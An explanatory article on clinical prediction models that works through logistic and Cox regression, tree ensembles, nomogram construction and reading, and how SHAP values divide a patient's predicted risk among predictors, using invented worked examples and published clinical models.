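# Explainability values for clinical prediction models and their use with nomograms

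## What does a clinical prediction model compute?

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from information such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory result. The output is usually a probability that the patient has a certain condition or will develop it. Well-known examples are the Gail model for breast cancer, the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures due to osteoporosis. Doctors use such estimates when deciding whether to refer a patient for more tests or start a treatment. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report these models, says that researchers publish thousands of new ones every year. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 900 models for decisions about breast cancer alone, and says that most models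 never reach the clinic.

The data behind these models usually form a table, with one row per patient and one column per recorded characteristic. The input columns are the predictors, which machine-learning papers call features. Another column holds the outcome, the event the model should predict. Developers fit the model to patients with known outcomes, and clinicians then use it to predict the outcome for new patients.

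A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a condition is present now, for instance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A prognostic model estimates the probability of an event within a stated period, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. Both can use the same arithmetic, but a prognostic risk is hard to interpret without its time span.

### Logistic regression

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the usual starting point is logistic regression. It multiplies each predictor by a fixed weight, the coefficient, and adds the products to a constant, the intercept. The result is the linear predictor, z:

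z = intercept + coefficient₁ × predictor₁ + coefficient₂ × predictor₂ + …

A sum like this can come out at −3 or at 12, so it cannot itself be a probability. Logistic regression treats it as the log-odds. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk: a risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and a risk of 50% to odds of 1. The natural logarithm of the odds can take any value, and it is 0 when the risk is 50%. To get from the log-odds back to a risk, one computes

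risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

*Visualizing Risk Prediction Models* (Van Belle and Van Calster, 2015) uses a model from the Framingham Heart Study as an example. The model estimates the four-year risk of intermittent claudication, which is leg pain during walking caused by narrowed arteries. It has seven predictors: age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure category, cigarettes per day, diabetes and coronary heart disease.

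A Cox model is the common choice when the outcome is the time until an event. It computes the same kind of weighted sum but uses it to raise or lower a baseline survival curve, which takes the place of the intercept in logistic regression. In the Framingham model for stroke after atrial fibrillation, baseline survival at five years is 0.8571, so a patient whose weighted sum equals the average has a five-year risk of 14.3%. The general formula for the risk is 1 − 0.8571^exp(patient's sum − average sum).

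### An invented model and an invented patient

A model with three predictors is enough to show most of what follows. Its numbers come from no study:

log-odds = −8 + 0.06 × age + 0.9 × diabetes + 0.02 × systolic pressure

Diabetes counts as 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who do not. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two blood pressure readings, in mmHg. The example patient is 70 years old and has diabetes and a systolic pressure of 150.

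| Predictor | Range in the population | Mean (SD) | Coefficient | Example patient | Coefficient × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 40 to 80 | 60 (10) | 0.06 | 70 | 4.2 |
| Diabetes | 0 or 1 | 20% have it | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 100 to 180 | 135 (15) | 0.02 | 150 | 3.0 |

The log-odds are −8 + 4.2 + 0.9 + 3.0 = 0.1. The risk is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)) = 0.525, or 52.5%. Within the ranges in the table, the model's estimates run from 2.7% (age 40, no diabetes, pressure 100) to 78.6% (age 80, diabetes, pressure 180).

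The coefficient for pressure is much smaller than the one for diabetes, but it is a weight per mmHg, and a difference of 45 mmHg changes the log-odds exactly as much as diabetes does. The 3.0 for pressure in the last column is measured from a pressure of zero, which no living patient has. Saying how much this patient's pressure "contributed" requires a more sensible starting point, and the size of the contribution depends on which one is chosen.

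### Additive models and interactions

The invented model is additive, meaning that its output, on some scale, is a sum of terms that each depend on one predictor. Here that scale is log-odds. Diabetes adds 0.9 to every patient's log-odds, whatever their age or pressure, but the resulting change in risk varies widely between patients. Diabetes raises the example patient's risk from 31.0% to 52.5%, an increase of 21.5 percentage points. For a 40-year-old with a pressure of 100, it raises the risk from 2.7% to 6.3%, an increase of less than 4 points. The increases differ only because the curve that converts log-odds to risk is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

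The terms of an additive model do not have to be straight lines. A developer can replace 0.06 × age with a curve that rises slowly until age 60 and quickly after that, and the model remains additive because the curve depends only on age.

An interaction breaks additivity because it makes the effect of one predictor depend on the value of another. Suppose the developer adds the term −0.02 × (age − 60) × diabetes to the equation. Diabetes now adds 1.3 to the log-odds at age 40, 0.7 at age 70 and 0.5 at age 80, so its effect is no longer a single number. It is also not obvious whether the extra term belongs to diabetes or to age, but any method that divides a prediction among the predictors has to assign it.

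A regression model is not necessarily additive. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, advise that a regression can include curved terms and interactions if there are enough patients to estimate them. However, each extra term needs more data to estimate, and the developer has to add it by hand.

### Tree ensembles

Tree-based models find curves and interactions without anyone specifying them. A single decision tree is a flow chart in which each fork compares one predictor with a threshold and each path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. An invented tree for the same population might first separate patients under 65 from the rest. It then splits the older patients by diabetes, predicting a risk of 45% for those who have it and 25% for those who do not. It splits the younger patients by systolic pressure, predicting 15% at 140 or above and 8%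 below. The example patient lands in the 45% leaf, and the path to that leaf is the whole explanation of the prediction. This tree contains an interaction, because diabetes raises the predicted risk by 20 percentage points in older patients but does not change it in younger ones.

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) gave single decision trees an "A+" for interpretability. He had once shown a tree of court delays to Colorado judges, and one left saying he had always known District N was slow. Breiman gave trees only a B for prediction.

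The remedy was to combine many trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defined the random forest, a method that grows each tree on a fresh random sample of the training patients and considers only a small random group of predictors at each fork. The trees therefore differ, and their errors partly cancel. Breiman's trees voted for a class, but a forest can also give a probability by averaging the trees' probabilities, as *Binary Classification* (2024) describes. In Breiman's essay, a forest cut a single tree's error rate from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer data set, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set.

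Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. Chen and Guestrin (2016) describe how XGBoost, one of the most widely used gradient boosting programs, does this. At each step, the algorithm adds the tree that most improves the model's fit, and it scales the new tree down so that later trees can improve the fit further. To make a prediction, the program adds up the scores of the leaves the patient falls into, one per tree. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total is a log-odds. If a model had three trees and the patient's leaf scores were 0.40, −0.15 and 0.05, the total would be 0.30 and the risk 57.4%.

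Real models are far larger. According to *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (Ki and Guntuboyina, 2026), XGBoost's default allows six forks in a row, and users typically build several hundred to a few thousand trees. Six forks in a row make up to 64 leaves, so 500 trees can hold 32,000 leaf scores. A computer can easily evaluate the resulting formula, but it has no single line where a reader could look up the effect of age, because age may occur at hundreds of forks, with different thresholds, and many of those forks sit below forks on other predictors.

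The depth of the trees is a bigger obstacle to interpreting the model than their number. Ki and Guntuboyina show that depth limits how many predictors can interact. Trees with a single fork cannot combine predictors, so even a thousand of them add up to one step-shaped curve per predictor, which is an additive model and easy to draw. Deeper trees can combine predictors, so their sum may not be additive. Breiman gave forests an "A+" for prediction and an "F" for interpretability, and called tracing a vote through 100 trees Herculean.

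Efthimiou and colleagues expect machine learning to add value when there are strong nonlinear effects and interactions, which may or may not be common in clinical data.

### Two ways to be right

Discrimination and calibration describe how good a model's estimates are, whatever the type of model. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, also called the c statistic, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome.

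A model can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Changing the intercept of the invented model from −8 to −7 keeps every patient in the same rank, so the AUC does not change. But the example patient's predicted risk rises from 52.5% to 75.0%, and at most one of those figures can be well calibrated.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) tests a logistic regression for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its developers had fitted it to 2,188 others. The AUC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was almost exactly what the model predicted. The estimates were good up to a predicted risk of about 15%, but too high above 20%. For patients at very high predicted risk, the observed risk was 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted. Riley and colleagues think the model might still be useful,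 because a doctor would probably treat high-risk and very-high-risk patients alike.

An explanation of a prediction accounts for the number that the model produced. If that number is too high, the explanation still divides it among the predictors and does not show the error.

### What a user asks of a risk estimate

Doctors use many models through online calculators, which take the predictor values and return a percentage. Van Belle and Van Calster object that such a calculator loses the interpretability of the original model, because it does not show which predictors contributed most to the estimate.

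A doctor who sees the 52.5% might ask how the model works in general, that is, which predictors matter most across all patients and how the risk changes as each one rises. Or the doctor might ask why this patient got this number. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) matches the two questions with different tools, because a description of the whole model (a "global" explanation) may not fit any one patient, and an explanation of one prediction (a "local" explanation) may not hold for the next patient. In the invented model, for example, age has the same coefficient for everybody, but it explains none of the difference in risk between a patient of exactly average age and the average patient.

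A nomogram is a chart of a regression model with one scale per predictor. The user reads off the points for each predictor, adds them up and converts the total to a risk. SHAP values take the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction in a chosen group of patients, and divide it among the predictors. They can be computed as readily for a tree ensemble as for a regression.

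## How does a nomogram turn a regression model into points?

A nomogram is a diagram for calculating the result of a formula. *Visualising statistical models using dynamic nomograms* (Jalali, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to the French mathematician Maurice d'Ocagne, who invented it in 1880 so that engineers could solve complicated equations quickly and precisely enough for practical work. A well-known medical example is Fagan's nomogram, which uses Bayes's theorem to convert the probability of a disease before a diagnostic test into the probability after it.

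Nomograms that add up points for a regression model are more recent. Frank Harrell wrote a widely used program for drawing them in the statistics language R, and its manual page, R Documentation's *Draw a Nomogram Representing a Regression Fit*, cites a 1978 paper by Lubsen, Pool and van der Does. In an early example from cancer, *A preoperative nomogram for disease recurrence following radical prostatectomy for prostate cancer* (1998), Michael Kattan and colleagues fitted a Cox model to data on 983 men. Their nomogram predicts whether the cancer will return after the prostate is removed, using only information available before the operation.

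Cancer doctors already had a common system for prognosis, TNM staging, which sorts patients by the tumour itself, its spread to lymph nodes and its spread to distant organs (metastasis). Balachandran, Gonen and colleagues (2015), in *Nomograms in Oncology*, explain why many wanted an alternative. Staging groups patients with the same anatomical spread even if their outlooks differ, ignores other influences on prognosis, such as how fast the tumour cells divide, and has too few stages to make full use of a continuous measurement. A regression model can use all of this information, and a nomogram lets a doctor apply the model by hand. Iasonos, Schrag and colleagues (2008), in *How to build and interpret a nomogram for cancer prognosis*, attribute the popularity of nomograms mainly to their ability to reduce a statistical model to a single probability for an individual patient.

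### The points formula

In a regression without curves or interactions, a predictor's contribution to the linear predictor is its coefficient multiplied by the patient's value. The nomogram counts this contribution from the lowest one the predictor can make within the plotted range, and then rescales it:

points = 100 × (contribution − lowest contribution of this predictor) / (widest range of contributions of any predictor)

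The denominator is the same for every predictor, so a point is worth the same amount of log-odds on every ruler. In the invented model, age has the widest range. Its contribution runs from 2.4 at age 40 to 4.8 at age 80, so 100 points equal 2.4 log-odds and one point equals 0.024. The example patient, who is 70 and has diabetes and a systolic pressure of 150, gets these points:

| Predictor | Contribution | Lowest contribution | Difference | Points | Length of ruler in points |
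|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Systolic pressure | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 41.7 | 66.7 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Total | | | 3.7 | 154.2 | |

To get back to a risk, one needs the log-odds of a patient with zero points. That patient is 40 years old, has no diabetes and has a pressure of 100, which gives −8 + 2.4 + 0 + 2.0 = −3.6. For everyone else,

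log-odds = −3.6 + 0.024 × total points.

With 154.2 points, the result is 0.1 and the risk is 52.5%, the same as the equation gave, because the points are only another way of writing the model.

The top line of a printed nomogram is a scale from 0 to 100 points. Each predictor has its own scale below it, and the scales for total points and risk are at the bottom. The reader finds the patient's age on the age scale, goes straight up to the points scale, notes the number and does the same for the other predictors. The reader then adds the points, finds the total on the total-points scale and goes straight down to the risk. According to Harrell's manual, a reader with a caliper can add the distances without writing anything down.

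The marks on the risk ruler are unevenly spaced because the relationship between log-odds and risk is curved. In the invented model, going from a risk of 5% to 10% takes 31 points, while going from 50% to 55% takes 8.

The value with the lowest contribution gets zero points, and it isn't always the lowest value. *Development and internal validation of a machine-learning model for 3-year mortality* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a nomogram for death within three years of lung cancer surgery. Body mass index had a negative coefficient in the model, so its ruler runs backwards, and a patient of normal weight gets more points than an obese one.

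### Categories and curves

A predictor with several categories enters a regression as a set of yes-or-no columns, one fewer than the number of categories. Each column has its own coefficient, which measures the difference from the category left out. The ruler has one mark per category. *Building a Nomogram for Metabolic Syndrome Using Logistic Regression* (Shin and Lee, 2022) does this for a model of metabolic syndrome, a combination of conditions such as obesity, high blood pressure and high blood sugar, in 17,584 Korean adults. Shin and Lee divided body mass index into three groups. The top group, 30 or above, gets 100 points, so an index of 30 and an index of 45 get the same points. The chart still reproduces the model faithfully, because the detail was lost when Shin and Lee formed the groups.

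Predictors with curved effects don't need to be grouped into categories. Developers often model these effects with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. The formula for points stays the same, except that the height of the curve replaces coefficient times value, and the marks on the ruler become unevenly spaced. Suppose log-odds rose by 0.02 per year of age up to 60 and by 0.10 per year after that. The total rise from 40 to 80 would still be 2.4, but the first twenty years would take up 17 points on the ruler and the last twenty would take up 83.

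If a curve goes down and then up again, two different values can have the same number of points. Harrell's program folds the scale back on itself, so the values run one way along the ruler and then return. Where a curve is flat, the program labels a single mark with a range of values.

### Why an interaction needs extra rulers

A ruler gives each value of a predictor one position, which works only if that value has the same effect in every patient. With an interaction, the effect differs between patients. For example, with the earlier extra term −0.02 × (age − 60) × diabetes, each year of age adds 0.06 to the log-odds of a patient without diabetes but 0.04 to those of a patient with it, so a single age ruler cannot be right for both.

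Harrell's solution is to draw a separate age ruler for each group. Each ruler also includes the effect of diabetes, so diabetes no longer has its own. Together the two rulers span 2.9 log-odds, which now corresponds to 100 points. The ruler for patients without diabetes runs from 0 points at age 40 to 83 at age 80, and the one for patients with diabetes runs from 45 to 100. The example patient, who is 70 and has diabetes, gets 86 points from the second ruler. Pressure adds 34 points, and the predicted risk is 47.5%. The chart does not show how many of the 86 points come from age and how many from diabetes, but the prediction does not require that split.

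Shin and Lee drew their interaction between age and sex differently, keeping the rulers for age and sex and adding another for the combination. In their example, a 50-year-old man gets 43 points for age, 14 for sex and 28 for being a man between 35 and 64. His other characteristics bring the total to 230 points, which corresponds to a probability of 90.7%. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader who looks only at the age ruler sees only part of his age's effect on the prediction.

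When both interacting predictors are continuous, the developer has to pick a few values of one and draw a ruler for the other at each value. The R manual gives an example with separate cholesterol rulers for ages 20, 40 and 60. A user with a 50-year-old patient would have to estimate a position between two rulers. If a predictor interacts with two others, the chart needs a ruler for every combination of their chosen levels, so three ages and two sexes require six rulers.

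Leaving interactions out to keep the chart simple can change the prediction. Jalali and colleagues fitted two models of survival on the Titanic, using age, sex and ticket class. For a 40-year-old man in first class, the model without interactions gives a survival probability of 0.41, and the model with all two-way interactions gives 0.35. They consider printed nomograms cumbersome for complex models and propose a web page with sliders instead, which calculates the prediction and draws its confidence interval. This saves the user from having to find the right ruler, but it doesn't show all the effects side by side.

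### One total, several time horizons

A nomogram for a Cox model uses the same predictor rulers for every time horizon, because the model's weighted sum does not involve time. A patient therefore has the same total points whether the prediction is for two years or five. Only baseline survival changes with the horizon, so the chart has a separate probability ruler at the bottom for each one.

Balachandran and colleagues work through a nomogram for patients who have had surgery for gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a tumour of the digestive tract. The patient's stomach tumour is 10 cm across, with 10 dividing cells in the area the pathologist examined. The size gives 54 points, the dividing cells 81 and the location in the stomach 0, for a total of 135. This total corresponds to a 30% chance of surviving without a recurrence on the two-year ruler and a 10% chance on the five-year ruler.

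A nomogram built from an ordinary Cox model ranks patients in the same order at every time horizon. If a predictor matters a lot in the first year and hardly at all later, the model averages the two effects, and the points reflect that average.

### What the length of a ruler means

The length of a ruler is the most its predictor can change the linear predictor within the plotted range, as a share of the largest such change for any predictor. For a straight-line effect, this is the range multiplied by the size of the coefficient, divided by the largest such product in the model. Unlike a coefficient, the length does not depend on the predictor's unit. In the simpler Titanic model, Jalali and colleagues could see at once that the effect of sex was comparable to that of a 70-year difference in age.

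The range over which a nomogram draws a predictor is not part of the regression model. According to RDocumentation, Harrell's program by default draws a continuous predictor over its total range in the data, extended to convenient round numbers, so one patient with an unusual value can lengthen that predictor's axis.

Suppose one patient in the invented population had a systolic pressure of 260 and the coefficients did not change. Pressure would span 3.2 log-odds instead of 1.6, and its ruler would become the longest, ahead of age. The age ruler would shrink from 100 points to 75, and the diabetes ruler from 37.5 to 28.1. The example patient's total would drop from 154.2 to 115.6, but the risk would still be 52.5%. A reader comparing the two charts might well conclude that pressure had become the most important predictor, even though the equation is the same in both.

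The developer can choose other limits. The program that summarises the data for the nomogram also stores a trimmed range, as R Documentation's *Distribution Summaries for Predictor Variables* explains. With 200 patients or more, this range runs from the tenth-lowest value to the tenth-highest. A ruler with these limits would be less sensitive to one patient's unusual value, but it would have no mark for patients with the most extreme values. Whatever the limits, points from two different nomograms are not comparable, because 100 points may represent a different amount of log-odds in each.

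### Rounded scores

A point score simplifies the model further by giving whole points to bands of values. The Framingham researchers published one for their model of intermittent claudication. Van Belle and Van Calster apply the model to a 55-year-old man with diabetes and high-normal blood pressure, who smokes six cigarettes a day and has a cholesterol level of 190 mg/dL. In the Framingham table his points are:

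| Predictor | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | male | 3 |
| Age | 55–59 | 2 |
| Cholesterol (mg/dL) | 170–209 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | high normal | 1 |
| Cigarettes per day | 6–10 | 2 |
| Diabetes | yes | 5 |
| Coronary heart disease | no | 0 |
| Total | | 14 |

A second table gives a four-year risk of 2% for 13 to 15 points. Van Belle and Van Calster's other patient is an 80-year-old man with diabetes, coronary heart disease, stage 1 hypertension and a cholesterol level of 289, who smokes 30 cigarettes a day. He scores 29 points, which corresponds to a risk of 24%.

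Anyone can do this sum in their head, which is an advantage over a nomogram, but the score is less precise. The man in the first example would get the same score at 59 as at 55, then one more point at 60. Van Belle and Van Calster note that there are no guidelines for where to put such boundaries and that a score may perform worse than the model behind it.

Rounding points to whole numbers introduces error into the predicted risk. If one point stands for 0.3 log-odds in the invented model, every 5 years of age or 15 mmHg of pressure adds one point, and diabetes adds 3. The example patient gets 6 points for age, 3 for pressure (rounded down from 3.3) and 3 for diabetes. The total of 12 points gives a risk of 50.0%, compared with 52.5% without rounding. That difference would rarely change a decision, but coarser bands and more predictors can produce larger errors.

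### Colour bars and contribution charts

Van Belle and Van Calster replaced the rulers with bars of equal length, in which colour shows the number of points. Dark green means a low contribution, and light green to ecru means a high one. An interaction between two continuous predictors appears as a coloured rectangle with one predictor along each axis, so the reader no longer has to choose among several rulers. Small triangles can mark one patient's values, and dashed lines can mark percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, to show whether a value is unusual. The weakness of this design is that numbers are harder to read off, and Jalali and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the user can match a colour to the legend.

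Their second design, the contribution chart, shows one patient's contributions. Each predictor has a horizontal bar whose length is its contribution, and a thin line that runs from the predictor's lowest contribution in the data to its highest. For the example patient, the age bar would reach 75 on a line that ends at 100. The diabetes bar would reach 37.5 and fill its line, because nobody can get more points for diabetes. In another version, each bar starts where the previous one ended, so the last bar ends at the total.

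The idea for the bars came from a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who used game theory to explain the predictions of any classifier, an early method related to SHAP values. Van Belle and Van Calster borrowed the display but counted from the lowest contribution, as a nomogram does. They mention counting from the average instead, as SHAP values do, but some bars would then be negative, which they think makes it harder to see which predictors contribute most.

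Van Belle and Van Calster also compare their charts with earlier ones by Björk and colleagues, who added predictors to the model one after another and plotted how the risk changed at each step. The size of each step depends on the order in which the predictors are added, whereas the bars in a contribution chart don't depend on order as long as the model is additive. Van Belle and Van Calster had not yet run a user study to test whether doctors understand the charts better than a plain nomogram.

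### Recovering the coefficients from a printed chart

Many papers print a nomogram without the coefficients. Because points are rescaled contributions, a reader can work backwards from the nomogram to the coefficients. Halilaj, Oberije and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Repository and Online Calculator of Prediction Models*, did this to put published cancer models online.

They first read several pairs of total points and probability from the bottom of the chart, with software that measures positions in an image. For a logistic model, they convert each probability to log-odds and fit a straight line:

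log-odds = a + b × total points

The slope b is the change in log-odds per point. Multiplying b by a category's points, or by a continuous predictor's points per unit, gives the coefficient.

Two readings from the invented model's nomogram give the change in log-odds per point. A risk of 10% is at 58.4 points and a risk of 50% is at 150 points. Their log-odds are −2.197 and 0, so each point adds 2.197 / 91.6 = 0.024 to the log-odds. The age ruler has 2.5 points per year, so each year adds 2.5 × 0.024 = 0.06, which is the original age coefficient.

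Halilaj and colleagues' example predicts whether chemotherapy and radiotherapy will leave no trace of oesophageal cancer in the tissue surgeons later remove. The chart gives 100 points for squamous cell carcinoma and 85 for an early T stage. The recovered coefficients are 0.72 and 0.61, with an intercept of −1.47. A man with both characteristics and a tumour of grade 1 or 2 has 185 points. The recovered equation gives him a probability of 46.5%, and the chart shows just over 45%.

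The accuracy depends on the resolution of the printed figure, and the method cannot recover the standard errors of the coefficients. Authors could spare readers the effort by reporting the exact points for each mark and the number of linear predictor units per point, both of which Harrell's program prints.

### What a reader cannot see on the chart

An ordinary nomogram doesn't mark the typical patient. Someone with zero points has the lowest-risk value of every predictor, and such a person may not exist in the data. The example patient gets slightly more points for pressure than for diabetes, but a pressure of 150 is only one standard deviation above the mean, whereas 80% of the population do not have diabetes. Someone describing what sets this patient apart would probably mention diabetes before pressure, and the ordinary chart doesn't help with this. Van Belle and Van Calster's percentile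 lines would supply some of the missing information.

Most charts also don't show uncertainty, and Iasonos and colleagues urge caution about this. Harrell's program can draw confidence bars but omits them by default. The bars are easy to misread. A bar beside the age ruler shows the uncertainty in the whole linear predictor when the other predictors are fixed at typical values, not the uncertainty in the points for age.

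A nomogram's risk scale can look precise even when the risks are wrong. In Liu and colleagues' lung cancer data, 166 of 350 patients (47%) had died within three years. Patients who died early entered the study automatically, while survivors entered only if the hospital could confirm that they were alive after three years, so deaths are probably overrepresented. If selection depended only on who died, the points would still be about right, but the percentages at the bottom would be too high. Liu and colleagues say their nomogram illustrates the model and is not an independently validated score, and they want others to recalibrate it before anyone treats its percentages as real risks.

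Few nomograms are thoroughly tested on patients outside the original study. Balachandran and colleagues list the nomograms that their hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, had put online. Of the 27 entries, 20 had only internal validation, which reuses the original patients. One of the hospital's nomograms estimates whether breast cancer has spread beyond the first lymph nodes that surgeons check. Its AUC was 0.77 in the original study and ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 in other groups of patients.

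## What is a SHAP value and how is it computed?

A SHAP value is one predictor's share of the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. It is positive if the patient's value for that predictor raises the prediction and negative if it lowers the prediction. The rule for calculating the shares comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s for dividing what a group earns together.

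### Dividing a joint gain

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP values, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked 52 people how three men should split $5 they had won together. The amount depended on the best score any of the men achieved. The first man got five questions right, the second four and the third none.

Shapley's answer is to imagine the men arriving one at a time in random order, each taking the amount his arrival adds to the winnings. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second man and $1 if he arrives after him. Both are equally likely, so he gets the average, $3. The second man adds $4 or nothing, so he gets $2. The third man adds nothing, so he gets nothing. People's answers agreed much better with this division than with the divisions given by two competing explanation methods, which suggests that people find it fair, at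 least in a problem this small.

A simpler rule would be to pay each man what the team would lose without him. The first man would get $1 and the others nothing, leaving $4 unpaid.

In general, with M players, player j gets

φⱼ = sum over all S of |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)).

S is any coalition (set of players) that does not include j, including the empty coalition, and |S| is its size. The value function v gives what a coalition would earn on its own, so the last bracket is what j adds by joining S. The factorial fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three players, this proportion is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the other two players alone, and 1/3 for both together.

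Four properties single out this formula:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total gain.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the players take part in two games and pool the winnings, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

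No other way of dividing the gain satisfies all four axioms. Shapley's original list had only three, because his version of efficiency also covered null players (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). Additivity is the hardest to defend as fair, but it is very useful for computation. A boosted ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so one can compute the shares for each tree and add them.

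### From players to predictors

To explain a prediction, one treats the predictors as the players. The value of a coalition is the model's average output when only the predictors in that coalition are known. With no predictors known, this is the base value, and with all of them known, it is the patient's own prediction. The gain to divide is the difference between the two, so efficiency becomes

patient's output = base value + sum of the SHAP values.

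Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the value function needs a rule for filling in the unknown predictors. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that this is often the most consequential modelling choice in the method. The hand calculations below use the interventional value function, which fills in the unknown predictors from patients in the reference population, regardless of the known values. The conditional value function instead fills them in from patients who share the known values, and can give different results when predictors are correlated.

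Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method used Shapley's formula. It estimated the shares by random sampling and filled in unknown predictors from the training data. Lundberg and Lee later added a theorem, a faster way to estimate the values for any model, and the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that consist of a constant plus one term per predictor, a form shared by six existing methods. They showed that only Shapley's formula gives such an explanation with three properties. The terms must add up to the prediction, and a missing input must get zero. The third property is consistency, which means that if the model changes so that a predictor adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its value must not fall. Some older measures are not consistent, including "gain", which ranks the predictors of a tree ensemble by how much their splits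 improve the fit. The theorem takes the value function as given, so it does not help in choosing one.

### Two interacting predictors by hand

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no predictors and an interaction:

log-odds = −3 + A + B + 2AB

A and B are independent, and half the population has each. The patient has both.

| Known predictors | Calculation | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 | −1.5 |
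| A | −3 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −3 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | −3 + 1 + 1 + 2 | 1 |

If A comes first, it raises the log-odds from −1.5 to −0.5, a gain of 1. If it comes second, it raises them from −0.5 to 1, a gain of 1.5. A's SHAP value is the average, 1.25, and B's is the same by symmetry. The two values add up to 2.5, the difference between the base value and the patient's log-odds.

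Each predictor's SHAP value of 1.25 is the sum of 0.5 from its own term and 0.75 from the interaction. The predictor's own term is 1 for this patient and 0.5 on average, a difference of 0.5. The interaction term is 2 for this patient and 0.5 on average, and SHAP divides the difference of 1.5 equally between A and B because they have the same role in the model.

### The shortcut for linear models

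A linear model needs no averaging over orders. With the interventional value function, each known predictor contributes its coefficient times the patient's value, and each unknown one its coefficient times the population mean. When a predictor joins a coalition, only its own term changes, and the change is the same whichever predictors are already known. The average over all orders is therefore that one difference:

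SHAP value = coefficient × (patient's value − mean)

The example patient from the earlier sections gets these values on the log-odds scale:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Patient's value − mean | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Age | 0.06 | 70 − 60 = 10 | 0.60 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.02 | 150 − 135 = 15 | 0.30 |

The base value is the log-odds at the population means, −8 + 3.6 + 0.18 + 2.7 = −1.52. Adding the three SHAP values to it gives a log-odds of 0.10, which corresponds to the 52.5% risk from before.

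Not having diabetes also gets a value, 0.9 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.18, because a patient without the disease is at slightly lower risk than a population in which one in five people has it.

Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the intercept alone as the base value of a linear model. This is correct only if the coefficient-times-mean terms add up to zero, as when every predictor has a mean of zero. In this example, the base value would be −8, and adding the SHAP values would give −6.38 instead of 0.10. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the version that includes the means.

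### Kernel SHAP

For most other models, the obvious method is to go through all the coalitions. Seven predictors have 128 coalitions, which a computer can handle easily. But the number doubles with each added predictor, so 20 predictors have about a million coalitions and 30 have about a billion. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten predictors.

Kernel SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses only a sample of the coalitions. It works for any model because it needs only the model's outputs:

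1. Draw a random sample of coalitions.
2. For each one, keep the patient's values for the known predictors, fill in the others from reference patients, run the model and average the outputs.
3. Write each coalition as a row of ones (known) and zeros (unknown), and fit a linear regression that predicts the averages from these rows.
4. Force the regression to give the base value when every entry is zero and the patient's prediction when every entry is one. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

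The regression recovers Shapley's formula because of how it weights the coalitions. A coalition of size s gets the weight

(M − 1) / (number of coalitions of size s × s × (M − s)).

With ten predictors, a coalition of one or nine predictors has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights, then gives the sampled coalitions equal weight in the regression.

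In the A-and-B model, knowing A alone raises the log-odds by 1, and so does knowing B alone, but the two coefficients have to add up to 2.5. The best fit sets each coefficient to 1.25, which is 0.25 more than either feature adds alone.

Kernel SHAP adapts the regression used in LIME, the main alternative to SHAP. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs for artificial cases close to the patient. Users have to choose how to define "close", and, as Aas and colleagues point out, the explanation compares the patient with similar cases instead of the whole population.

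Kernel SHAP spends most of its computing time running the model. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 reference patients, explaining one patient takes 200,000 predictions. The result also has random error, so a second run gives slightly different values. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled coalitions, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions. They also give a formula for the size of the error, which software could use to print a margin of error next to each value.

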